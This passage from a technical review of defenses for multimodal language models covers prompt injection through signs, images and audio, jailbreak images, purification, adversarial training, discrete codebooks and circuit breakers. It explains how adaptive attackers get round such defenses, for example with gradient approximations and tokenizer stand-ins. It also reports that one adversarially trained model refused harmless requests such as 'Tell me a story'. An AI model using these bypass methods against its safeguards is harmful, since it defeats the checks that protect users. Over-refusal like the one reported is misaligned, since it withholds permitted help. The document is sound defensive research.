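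In one driving demonstration with edited street scenes, an unprotected agent drove past a "Road Closed" sign, but the protected one stopped. In another, the unprotected agent followed an instruction on a billboard to turn right, while the protected one drove on. These are single cases, and Chang and colleagues wrote the rules for particular uses. They expect attackers to adapt, for example by making false signs sound official. A convincing false warning could still stop a delivery robot, although stopping is usually safer than obeying a false instruction to move.

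An instruction hierarchy can accommodate such signs if the model treats them as evidence. A "Road Closed" sign indicates that the road ahead is probably blocked, and a user who asked to drive ahead would presumably want to know that. The model can then change the plan without giving the sign authority over the user. A billboard that reads "turn right" provides no comparable reason to turn. This approach fits the Model Spec's default of treating instructions in images as information, but it requires the model to judge how believable a sign is, which it cannot do just by ranking sources.

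The three-step arrangement did much worse against optimized noise. When the noise was made for the Qwen agent, the arrangement reduced attack success only from 94% to 56%. The noise contains no words to transcribe, so the judging step has little to judge, and the noise may also mislead the call that describes the picture.

### Training a model to disregard part of its input

When a planted instruction occupies its own part of a picture or recording, developers can train the model to answer as if that part were empty. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with images, sound and video. The idea resembles Wallace and colleagues' rule for conflicts in text, which was to give the answer the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction.

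The method uses two copies of one model. The first copy stays fixed and receives the input with the injected part replaced by a white patch, silence or black frames. The second receives the attacked input and learns to match the first copy's predictions. At each token of its reply, training reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid \bar{x}, y_{<t})\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

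Here $x$ is the attacked input, $\bar{x}$ is the version with the blank, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the fixed copy and $\pi_\theta$ is the copy being trained. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are equal. Only training requires the location of the injection, and afterwards the model receives ordinary input.

Injected speech harmed a model with 3 billion parameters mostly in cases where the model did not follow it. The undefended model followed the speech at least partly in 18.4% of cases, but its accuracy on the user's questions fell from 60.6% to 25.9%. With an earlier defense, ARGUS, the model almost never followed the speech, but its accuracy was still only 33.1%. After the new training, the model never followed the speech and answered 60.1% of questions correctly. Results for images and video were similar.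 With two other training methods, the model also never or almost never followed injected instructions, but its accuracy was somewhat lower in most tests.

Prompts meant to make the model ignore injected instructions were unreliable. With one of them, a larger model followed instructions in videos 39.2% of the time, up from 18.7%.

Hong and colleagues placed each injection in a separate block of text, stretch of speech or video clip, and did not test attackers who adapt to the defense. In practice, an injected instruction may overlap with something the user needs, such as a price tag written across a photograph of a product. The training also treated every inserted instruction as unwanted, and nobody has tested whether a model trained this way would still recognize a "Road Closed" sign. The method does not extend directly to an optimized perturbation that covers a whole picture, because blanking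 the affected region would remove the picture.

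## Cleaning inputs before the model reads them

When an adversarial perturbation covers a whole picture, a system can slightly alter the entire picture to try to break the perturbation while keeping the content recognizable. Researchers call this purification. Like SmoothLLM, it relies on the fact that finely optimized adversarial inputs often stop working when their details change.

Whoever operates the model runs the purifier, so it can protect an honest user from a planted image, or a hosted model from a malicious user. Qi and colleagues point out that it offers no protection when attackers run the model themselves, because they can leave the purifier out.

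### Compression, blurring, resizing and noise

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image operations. JPEG compression cuts a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, shrinking merges groups of pixels into one, and added noise shifts every value by a small random amount. These operations damage fine detail more than broad shapes, which are usually enough for a model to recognize a dog or a van.

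Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, tested a trainable form of JPEG compression on LLaVA against attacks meant to ruin its captions. The compression took about a hundredth of a second per image. It restored about two thirds of the lost quality when the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, but almost none when the limit was 16/255.

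Resizing can even help an attacker, since the pictures that Trail of Bits built show their hidden instruction only after a system shrinks them.

### Adding noise, then removing it

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by adding random noise to pictures and then predicting how to take it away. DiffPure, a method from 2022, uses such a model as a purifier for image classifiers. It begins by mixing the incoming picture with noise:

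$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

Here $x_0$ is the picture, including any perturbation, and $\eta$ is noise drawn from a normal distribution. The number $\alpha_t$ starts near 1 and falls toward 0 as $t$ grows, so a larger $t$ means a fainter picture and more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, filling in details typical of ordinary pictures, and the language model receives only the result.

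The operator has to choose the noise level, $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. At a level of 0.25, the noise is about a quarter as strong as the picture. At 0.5 it is 58% as strong, and at 0.75 it is 13% stronger than the picture. If the level is too low, enough of the perturbation survives for the diffusion model to preserve it as part of the scene. Too much noise also wipes out real details, and the diffusion model fills in plausible replacements, such as different letters on a sign.

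Fu and colleagues measured both errors by comparing two fixed settings of DiffPure with a method that adjusts the noise to each image. With light noise, DiffPure's caption scores were 5 points lower than the other method's when the attack could change pixels by up to 2/255. They were 18 points lower at 8/255, where the attack was also designed to account for the purifier. With heavier noise, they were 11 to 12 points lower at every attack strength. Light noise left more of the stronger attacks in place, while heavier noise removed about the same amount of detail each time.

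### DiffPure against jailbreak images

Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure on the images they had optimized to make MiniGPT-4 produce toxic text. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, at three noise levels. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs on the toxicity benchmark described earlier. The figure was 34.8% with an ordinary photograph.

| Largest pixel change | No purification | Level 0.25 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.75 |
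|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

The middle level removed most or all of the attack's effect in every row. All three levels removed the effect of the unlimited attack, probably because that image started as random static and contained no ordinary scene for the diffusion model to preserve. At the smallest budget, 16/255, the lowest level left 80% of the increase in toxicity and the highest left 71%, so Qi and colleagues overstate the result when they describe all three levels as effective.

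Oddly, the smallest perturbation was the hardest to remove, and more noise sometimes worked less well. The test used one optimized image per budget, so this pattern may reflect quirks of those four images. Qi and colleagues also didn't purify the ordinary photograph for comparison, so the figures below 34.8% don't establish that purification made the model safer than usual.

The attacker in this test knew nothing about the purifier. Qi and colleagues warned that DiffPure might fail against an attack designed with the defense in mind.

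### Blocked gradients and real robustness

An adaptive attacker treats the purifier $p$ and the model as one system and looks for an image that still works after purification. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image is

$$\nabla_x L = J_p(x)^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the purified image and the matrix $J_p$ describes how each purified pixel responds to each original one. Purifiers make $J_p$ hard to use. Rounding, as in JPEG compression, makes it zero almost everywhere, and random noise changes it from one run to the next. A long chain of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory to differentiate, and the gradient may shrink to nothing or grow out of control along the way.

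A defense can defeat a gradient attack without removing the inputs that would fool the model. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. An attacker may still find those inputs with another kind of search, as with discrete text.

Evaluators normally handle randomness by averaging gradients over several runs. When they can't differentiate a step, they normally run the real purifier forward but replace its Jacobian $J_p$ with the identity matrix when computing the gradient, as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This approximation works well for a purifier that changes little, but it is misleading for one that erases the attacker's pattern. The true gradient along that pattern is close to zero, while the approximation treats the pattern as if it had passed through, so the attacker uses many steps on changes that the purifier will remove.

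The stricter test computes the true gradient through the denoising chain. To save memory, an evaluator can work backward one segment at a time and recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, list this technique among the established methods for image classifiers. Attacks that differentiate through the chain showed that DiffPure was less robust on classifiers than its original tests had suggested. Neither of the two studies of vision-language models discussed next attacked a diffusion purifier this way.

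### Adjusting the noise to each picture

DiffCAP, Fu and colleagues' adjustable method, adds noise to a picture in small steps. After each step, an image encoder turns the noisy picture into a vector, and the software compares that vector with the one from the step before. Once the similarity reaches 0.96, the software stops adding noise and a diffusion model cleans the picture.

Fu and colleagues chose this threshold by adding noise to 100 photographs and their attacked copies until the two groups' similarity scores became statistically indistinguishable. They drew on work on certified robustness, which uses noise to obtain proofs of robustness. But the vectors of clean pictures also stabilize as noise increases, so a stable vector suggests, but does not prove, that the attack is gone.

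The table compares defenses on LLaVA when the attacker doesn't know about them. The caption score measures how closely a caption matches the ones people wrote for the same photograph, and it can exceed 100. The reading score is the percentage of correct answers to questions about text in pictures. Each test used 500 images, so small differences mean little.

| Defense | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 16/255 | Reading, no attack | Reading, 4/255 | Seconds per image |
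|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| JPEG | 113.3 | 77.2 | 5.0 | 34.6 | 21.1 | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 100.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 109.7 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 1.1 |

Both diffusion methods undid nearly all of the damage to captions, but they did much more harm to a model's ability to read text in images. Even without an attack, LLaVA lost 44% of its correct answers with DiffPure and 24% with DiffCAP. An assistant that reads receipts or screenshots would therefore be less accurate whether or not anyone had tampered with the pictures.

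DiffCAP was also less automatic than its design suggests. For attacks stronger than 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum amount of noise by hand. An operator doesn't know how strong an attack will be, so they would have to apply that minimum to every picture.

Another purifier in the comparison, CLIPure, shows why results on classifiers may not carry over to language models. It cleans a summary vector from the image encoder instead of the pixels. Under attack at 4/255, it raised a classifier's accuracy from zero to 80% on one set of photographs, but LLaVA's captions scored 3.4, about the same as with no defense. This is probably because LLaVA relies on the encoder's other vectors, which CLIPure does not clean.

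DiffCAP also worked against images built to make a model describe a scene other than the one shown. Fu and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4 with such images and measured how closely its answers matched the false scene. The average similarity was 0.42 for clean images, 0.76 under the strongest attack and 0.44 after purification. These attacks were also built without knowledge of the purifier.

In a separate test, the attacker knew DiffCAP's encoder, stopping rule and threshold, and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. LLaVA's caption score fell only from 122.2 on clean photographs to 114.9. Another model, OpenFlamingo, had the largest relative drop in caption score, from 62.7 to 50.6. These results are weak evidence for the defense because the attack ran for only 50 steps, used the identity shortcut, and averaged over just three noisy runs. Averaging should make the attack stronger,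 but it made it weaker in four of the eight comparisons. That could be chance, since each comparison used 100 images, but it also suggests that the search was far from the worst case.

### Removing a few soft tokens

In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) delete part of the language model's input instead of changing the pixels. In tests on attacked pictures, they set short runs of neighbouring soft tokens to zero. Most of these deletions made no difference, but deleting certain narrow runs stopped the attack. This suggested that the attacks relied on a few soft tokens.

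Their defense finds those tokens by computing a score for each one:

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \big\rVert_2$$

Here $e_j$ is a soft token and $h_1$ is the last internal vector the model computes before it writes the first token of its reply. A high score means a small change to the soft token would strongly affect the length of that vector. The software sets the highest-scoring 5% of soft tokens to zero, which would be about 13 of the 256 that Gemma 3 uses for an image.

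Against attackers who didn't know about the defense, masking cut the average success rate of one family of prompt injections from 91–100% to below 2% on all three models tested. DiffPure cut the rate to zero but was much slower, adding 3.9 seconds to a 3.3-second reply, compared with 0.2 seconds for masking.

With the defense in place, attacks still succeeded 25% of the time when the attacker's desired reply began with the same token as the model's normal answer, compared with 1% otherwise. The defense also let through 14% of attacks that used a large moving patch, down from 48%.

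Zhang and colleagues then gave attackers full knowledge of the defense and 1,000 optimization steps. The table shows the success rates of jailbreak images made with the better of two adaptive methods.

| Largest pixel change | No defense (%) | Masking, attacker unaware (%) | Masking, attacker aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| 64/256 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 31.8 |

Masking still helped, but at the larger budget it stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A third adaptive method made no progress in 10,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, so the method's failure may be another case of gradient obfuscation and is weak evidence of robustness.

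The paper's main text reports virtually no loss on ordinary tasks, but the appendix shows one model's score on a general benchmark falling from 62.3 to 56.8 and its accuracy on tiny objects in very large photographs falling from 67.6% to 61.8%. A soft token can score highly because it matters to the answer, whether or not an attacker has altered it.

### Purifying recordings

AudioPure applies the DiffPure procedure to sound. The most detailed recent test was on speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person, not on language models. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared AudioPure with plain added noise and with a network they trained to choose helpful noise. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts strangers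 as often as it rejects the right person.

| Defense | No attack (%) | Attacker unaware of defense (%) | Attacker aware of defense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – |
| Plain noise | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |

When the attacker was unaware of the defense, the denoising step made little difference. AudioPure's error rate was 3.85%, and it was 4.05% when Bai and colleagues removed the denoising and kept only the noise. In the weighted-sum model described earlier, random noise would not cancel the attacker's shift, so these perturbations must depend on finer features of the network than that model includes.

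Once the attacker could compute gradients through the defense, the error rate rose to 41.6% with plain noise but only to 10.4% with AudioPure, although the two had almost the same effect on sound quality. The attack ran for 50 steps, too few to show whether denoising makes the system more robust or just makes the gradients harder to use.

AudioPure takes about 0.05 seconds per second of sound, or half a minute for a ten-minute recording. It also makes speech sound much worse. Purification lowered the quality of attacked recordings from 3.8 to 1.4 on the standard scale, which ends at about 4.5. A verifier can still work with such audio, but a language model that uses tone or background sounds might not.

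An operator can avoid the loss of quality by using the purifier only as a detector. The system compares its results before and after purification and rejects the recording if they differ greatly. With AudioPure, this caught 95% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, again against an attacker who didn't know about the defense. A similar method worked little better than chance against AudioHijack, which targets audio language models, so figures from speaker verification may overstate how well detection works for those models.

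The roles are reversed in voice-cloning protection, where speakers add a perturbation to their own recordings so that a cloning program can't copy their voice, and the would-be cloner tries to remove it. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that speaker-verification systems accepted only about 10% of clones made from protected recordings, but 60% to 65% when the recordings were first purified with AudioPure. Simple transformations raised the rate only to between 15% and 26%.

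Fan and colleagues also let the protector adapt to the purifier. Against their own, stronger purifier, one verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones. The protector had full access but relied on the identity shortcut or on gradients through only the first stage of the purifier, so the result has the same weakness as the adaptive test of DiffCAP. A cloner also has an advantage that the operator of a language model lacks, because the cloner can wait until the speaker publishes the recording and then pick a purifier that the speaker never anticipated. An operator has to choose a purifier before the attack, and attackers can study it for as long as they like.

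### What a perfect purifier would leave in place

A diffusion model learns to restore what ordinary pictures contain, including writing. A clear note that reads "reply in French" is part of the scene, so a perfect purifier would return it unchanged. Real purifiers garble small print. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly added two prices on a wine list to get $249.98, but answered $233.98 after DiffPure had processed the picture. Garbling might stop some planted instructions, but an attacker can write in larger letters. It also causes errors for honest users, who can't change the print on a menu. Even hidden text can survive milder processing, as it did when Zhao and colleagues tried compression and blurring.

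Spoken instructions also survive cleaning. On clean recordings of people reading aloud, the speech recognizer Whisper got 3.2% of words wrong after AudioPure, compared with 3.9% before. An instruction inserted into a meeting recording would still be as intelligible as the rest of the meeting.

Purification also cannot make a harmful request harmless. Fu and colleagues paired one of Qi and colleagues' attacks with 40 harmful prompts on MiniGPT-4. The model complied with 16 of them when the image was clean, 24 when it was attacked, and 14 after purification. At best, purification returns a model to its ordinary behavior with a clean image, which can include complying with harmful requests.

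## Training for robustness and converting inputs to discrete codes

In adversarial training, developers train the model on attacked inputs until it handles them correctly. Unlike purification, which changes only the input, this builds the protection into the weights. An attacker who runs the model privately therefore can't just leave the protection out, although they could try to fine-tune it away.

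Mądry and colleagues describe the training as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

For a training example $x$ with correct answer $y$, the inner part looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most within the budget. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on these perturbed inputs. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers often approximate it with about ten steps of projected gradient descent. If that search is too weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

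The inner search runs again for every example, so the compute it needs largely determines whether the training is practical. Gradients make continuous inputs easier to search, which helps defenders as well as attackers. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares two searches for language models. An earlier method, R2D2, trains against optimized text suffixes and needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to find one. Perturbing the embeddings of the request took 10 forward and 10 backward passes. One training batch took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embeddings, although R2D2's batch was four times as large. Over a whole training run, one of the paper's new methods needed 299 times fewer passes than R2D2.

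### Robust image encoders

Many models that accept images, including LLaVA, use the image encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that CLIP's average accuracy on 14 image collections fell from 62% to 0.05% when an attacker could change each pixel value by 1/255. Because LLaVA keeps the encoder separate from the language model, a developer can harden the encoder and put it back without retraining anything else.

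TeCoA, a method from 2023, trains the encoder to match attacked photographs with the right class names from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identified two problems with this. The encoder adapts to ImageNet's classes at the expense of everything else. The training also considers only the direction of each vector, so its length can drift, and LLaVA's language model depends on the length too. Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. It trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked picture $z$ the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean picture $x$:

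$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{x}\ \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\lVert \phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

FARE took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The later Sim-CLIP also keeps the new vectors close to the original ones.

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) changed the training objective. A small multimodal model describes both a clean picture and its attacked copy. The encoder then learns to make the first description more likely for the clean picture and the second less likely for the attacked one. Another term in the objective rewards the correct description of the attacked picture. The small model's language component has only 450 million parameters, but the trained encoder also works in larger systems.

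The table gives results for LLaVA with 7 billion parameters. Each encoder was trained with a budget of 2/255 unless the table lists a different one. The caption and reading scores are the same ones used in the purifier tests.

| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Reading, no attack | Reading, 2/255 | Reading, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
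| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 24.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 |
| Sim-CLIP | 111.2 | 54.5 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 35.5 | 24.2 | 17.6 |

DiffPure kept the caption score at 105 under attacks of 4/255, more than twice AdPO's score, but those attackers didn't know about DiffPure. Attackers of the robust encoders compute gradients through the encoder itself, which is as easy to differentiate as the original, so the robust encoders' scores are much closer to a worst case. Even with AdPO, an attack of 4/255 removes more than half of the caption score and half of the correct reading answers.

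Making a model write an exact sentence is harder than making it write a bad caption. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write six chosen sentences, such as false financial news, using 25 pictures for each sentence and 10,000 optimization steps per picture. At 4/255, the attack worked all 150 times with the original encoder but never with FARE or TeCoA encoders trained at that perturbation size. The attack succeeded much less often with 500 steps, so a shorter test could have made a weak defense look strong.

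Robust encoders also weakened jailbreak images. Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA with 40 harmful requests. With clean pictures, the model complied with 12 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. With attack images at a budget of 32/255, those numbers rose to 28 and 16. At 64/255, the model still complied with 23 requests using FARE, compared with 36 using the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate the protection. A malicious user can also use a budget larger than 64/255.

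The loss of usefulness depends on the kind of picture. Training with FARE at 4/255 lowered average accuracy on 13 image collections outside ImageNet from 73.1% to 61.1%, but accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. AdPO loses much less on the tasks in the table, though those tasks don't include satellite images.

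Keeping a new encoder compatible with CLIP may limit how robust it can become. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) dropped that requirement. They took encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on huge collections of web images and captions, and trained LLaVA's other parts around them. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by an average of 28 points over encoders made to fit existing models, and question-answering accuracy by 11.7%. Adversarial training of the combined system then added another 1.9 points and 4.3%. The same training made a system with the ordinary CLIP encoder worse on both clean and attacked pictures, so Malik and colleagues consider a robust encoder a prerequisite for it.

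That finding is a problem for models such as Gemma 4 12B, which have no separate encoder to replace. Their developers would have to build robustness into the early layers of the language model.

### Perturbing embeddings and hidden layers

Xhonneux and colleagues applied adversarial training to the language model. Their method CAT starts with a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. It moves the embedding of each token in the request by a small amount $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to lower

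$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

The first two terms favor the refusal over the harmful answer. The last term trains the model to give good answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$, and without it a model can learn to refuse everything. A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests because it penalizes the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

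The perturbation budget was between 5% and 10% of the average size of a token's embedding, so training never exposed the models to anything like the unlimited vectors in an embedding attack. The aim was to resist text attacks. On Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, attacks written by another language model succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. After CAPO, the smaller model Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main comparison. Each test used only 40 harmful requests, so even when no attack succeeded, the true attack success rate could still be about 7%. Fine-tuning without perturbations did not make the models more robust, which suggests that the perturbations caused the gain.

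These models lost some accuracy on knowledge tests, but such tests can miss a more serious problem, which is that a model refuses harmless requests. Evaluators often present the questions without the markers that set up a chat, so a model that refuses nearly everything in a chat may still score well. The R2D2 version of Zephyr refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely. It also answered a polite version of a dangerous request that it refused as a command. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own models, though those refused far fewer harmless requests. The harmful training examples were mostly commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands.

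Training on small embedding changes also helped against images. In *Q-MLLM*, presented in February 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues compared their own defense with CAT and R2D2. They fine-tuned LLaVA's language model separately with CAT and R2D2, reconnected the image encoder, and optimized images with full access to the weights. With no limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded 73.8% of the time on ordinary LLaVA, 63.1% after R2D2 and 16.9% after CAT. This is consistent with how the two methods differ, since R2D2 trains only on the vectors of real tokens and an image can produce other vectors. CAT also cut the success rate of harmful requests written in the image from 57.0% to 11.4%. It did not help on a benchmark of images generated from harmful prompts, where attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time after CAT and 35.2% without it.

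The inner search can also perturb vectors deeper in the network. In latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, the trainer changes the output of a hidden layer and trains the later layers to behave well anyway. A change at that depth can represent the effect of an input that the trainer has not found, whether text, image or sound. But it may also be a change that no input could cause, and training against it then lowers the model's accuracy somewhat for no benefit. Casper and colleagues did not aim the perturbations at particular harmful outputs. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the training in some cases made language models more likely to forget triggers planted by poisoned data. BEEAR does something similar with its shared perturbation.

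### Replacing image vectors with codes

Q-MLLM, Zhao and colleagues' defense, is meant to keep attackers from obtaining a gradient. It keeps LLaVA's design but adds two codebooks, which are lists of learned vectors. The encoder turns a picture into 576 patch vectors and one vector that summarizes the whole scene. The system replaces each patch vector with the closest of 16,000 entries in one codebook, and the language model receives only those entries. For a safety check, the system replaces the summary vector with the closest of 128 entries in the other codebook. If a summary entry mostly matches harmful pictures in a small labelled set, the system refuses any picture that maps to it.

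Optimized images succeeded up to 73.8% of the time on LLaVA but never on Q-MLLM, even with unlimited pixel changes. Qi and colleagues' attack drew a harmful answer to one of 40 requests, and Q-MLLM also gave a harmful answer to that request without any image. The safety check helped Q-MLLM refuse 75.9% of unaltered harmful pictures, compared with 66.8% for the best alternative. The check wrongly flagged 3.6% of neutral pictures.

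Q-MLLM lost little usefulness. Its average score on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't there fell from 83.3 to 78.9, and its score on a broad test of visual conversation fell from 29.2 to 27.9. It answered science questions better than LLaVA did, and its replies took about 5% longer.

Attacks that write a harmful request as text in the image succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% on LLaVA. These attacks don't use gradients, so blocking gradients can't explain the improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the codebook degrades the harmful content before the language model receives it.

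Discrete codes reduce how much an attacker controls. Choosing one of 16,000 entries at each of 576 positions gives about 8,000 bits, far fewer than 576 unconstrained vectors would carry. But a 20-token text suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries only about 300 bits, and such suffixes jailbreak many models. Q-MLLM's codes therefore still allow more than enough choices for an attack, provided the attacker can find one that works.

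### Getting gradients past the codes

Suppose a system rounds its input to the nearest whole number. An input of 0.48 gives 0, and so does any input slightly above or below it, so the gradient is zero. An attacker who wants a higher output can compute the gradient as if the output equaled the input. That gradient is positive, so they raise the input to 0.51, which the system rounds to 1. Evaluators use this identity shortcut on purifiers, and for codes it is called the straight-through estimator. Developers also use it, because they can't otherwise train a codebook together with the network in front of it.

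Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, used the estimator to attack systems that turn pictures into codes. The tokenizer UniTok, used as a classifier, averaged 84.1% accuracy on three image collections. An attack with a budget of 2/255 reduced this to 0.0%. A multimodal language model built on UniTok fell from 66.9% to 10.0% on questions about pictures.

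They also found an attack that doesn't use the codebook. It pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original values, and the codes change as a result. This attack needs no access to the language model and often did nearly as much damage as an attack on the whole system. But changing the codes isn't enough by itself. With another tokenizer, even failed attacks changed about 125 of the 128 codes for a picture, so the new codes often kept enough of the old meaning for the attack to fail.

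Discrete codes may give slight protection. The UniTok model and LLaVA had similar accuracy on one set of questions without an attack, but under an attack at 2/255, UniTok kept 14.4% accuracy and LLaVA kept 2.9%. The gap could also come from the different language models, or from attacks that work less well with approximate gradients.

Adversarial training helped much more. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained only UniTok's encoder, using a version of FARE's objective and perturbations of up to 8/255. The multimodal model then answered 47.1% of questions correctly under attacks of 2/255 and 39.4% under attacks of 4/255, up from 10.0% and 6.4%. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 66.9% to 59.1%.

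Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, had already tried to jailbreak Chameleon, a family of models from Meta that converts each picture into 1,024 codes and processes them like words. They trained a small network to approximate the conversion smoothly, so that gradients could pass through it. A single image optimized with this network drew harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 requests it was not optimized for, compared with 2.5% without an attack.

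That figure does not apply to Chameleon as a company would deploy it, because it was measured with the tokenizer's stand-in still in place. When the researchers tested the real tokenizer, using a separate image for each request, the attack success rate fell from 70.0% to zero for images built with a stand-in that produces embeddings directly, and from 71.3% to 47.5% for images built with one that produces a weighted mixture of codes. An attacker who runs Chameleon privately can keep the stand-in, but could just as well write embeddings into the model. For a hosted copy, the relevant rate is 47.5%.

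With the real tokenizer in place, images did worse than optimized text suffixes, which succeeded 63.8% of the time on the same model. Converting images to codes did not stop the attack, but in this test it removed the advantage in success rate that images otherwise had over text. The image search still took about a third as much computation as the text search. The images also failed on a larger Chameleon model, and jailbreak images usually fail to transfer between models.

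A perplexity filter, which flags prompts with high perplexity, would not have caught the jailbreak images. Because Chameleon converts images to discrete codes and assigns probabilities to them, Rando and colleagues could measure the perplexity of whole prompts. Prompts with jailbreak images had lower perplexity than prompts with ordinary pictures.

Small choices determined whether the attack worked. A bad value for one parameter of the stand-in reduced the success rate on the real tokenizer from 47.5% to zero. An evaluator who tried only that value could have concluded that discrete codes made Chameleon safe.

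This is the main reason to doubt Q-MLLM's perfect scores. Zhao and colleagues report no attack that deliberately approximates the codebook, although their own training uses such an approximation. They varied the step size of the ordinary attack on one harmful request. At the standard size, the loss fell for about 250 steps and then leveled off, which they attribute to the codebook blocking the gradient. But if no gradient had reached the pixels, the loss would not have fallen at all. Some approximation may have been active by accident, but an untuned one is a poor test of the defense. The plateau shows that this search stalled, which gradient obfuscation would cause even if a successful adversarial image existed.

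Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether Q-MLLM withstands attacks that search without gradients. They also didn't test attacks that make the model misdescribe a picture, where the risk may be greater. Q-MLLM uses the ordinary CLIP encoder, so an attacker could try to alter one picture so that its patch vectors resemble another's, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did with UniTok. If the vectors were close enough, the codebook would assign the altered picture the other's codes. A robust encoder in front of the codebooks would address this more directly than the codebooks do.

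### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a different defense that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, stopped most of the attacks on Chameleon. Training pushes the internal vectors that accompany harmful output away from their usual directions while keeping the vectors for ordinary conversations as they were. When a protected model starts to produce something harmful, this change disrupts its computation and the answer becomes incoherent. The method is much simpler than adversarial training because it doesn't search for attacks during training. It also doesn't depend on how the harmful request arrived.

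Rando and colleagues added circuit breakers to Chameleon using only text, then optimized new attacks against the protected model. The table gives the success rates in percent. Each request had its own attack, and the image attacks still used the stand-in.

| Attack | Ordinary Chameleon | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Image, mixture of codes | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| Image, direct embeddings | 70.0 | 3.8 |
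| Text suffix | 63.8 | 10.0 |

Protection learned from text therefore carried over to images, even when the image could produce vectors that matched no code. The most successful single image used across many requests still worked 10.0% of the time, down from 72.5%.

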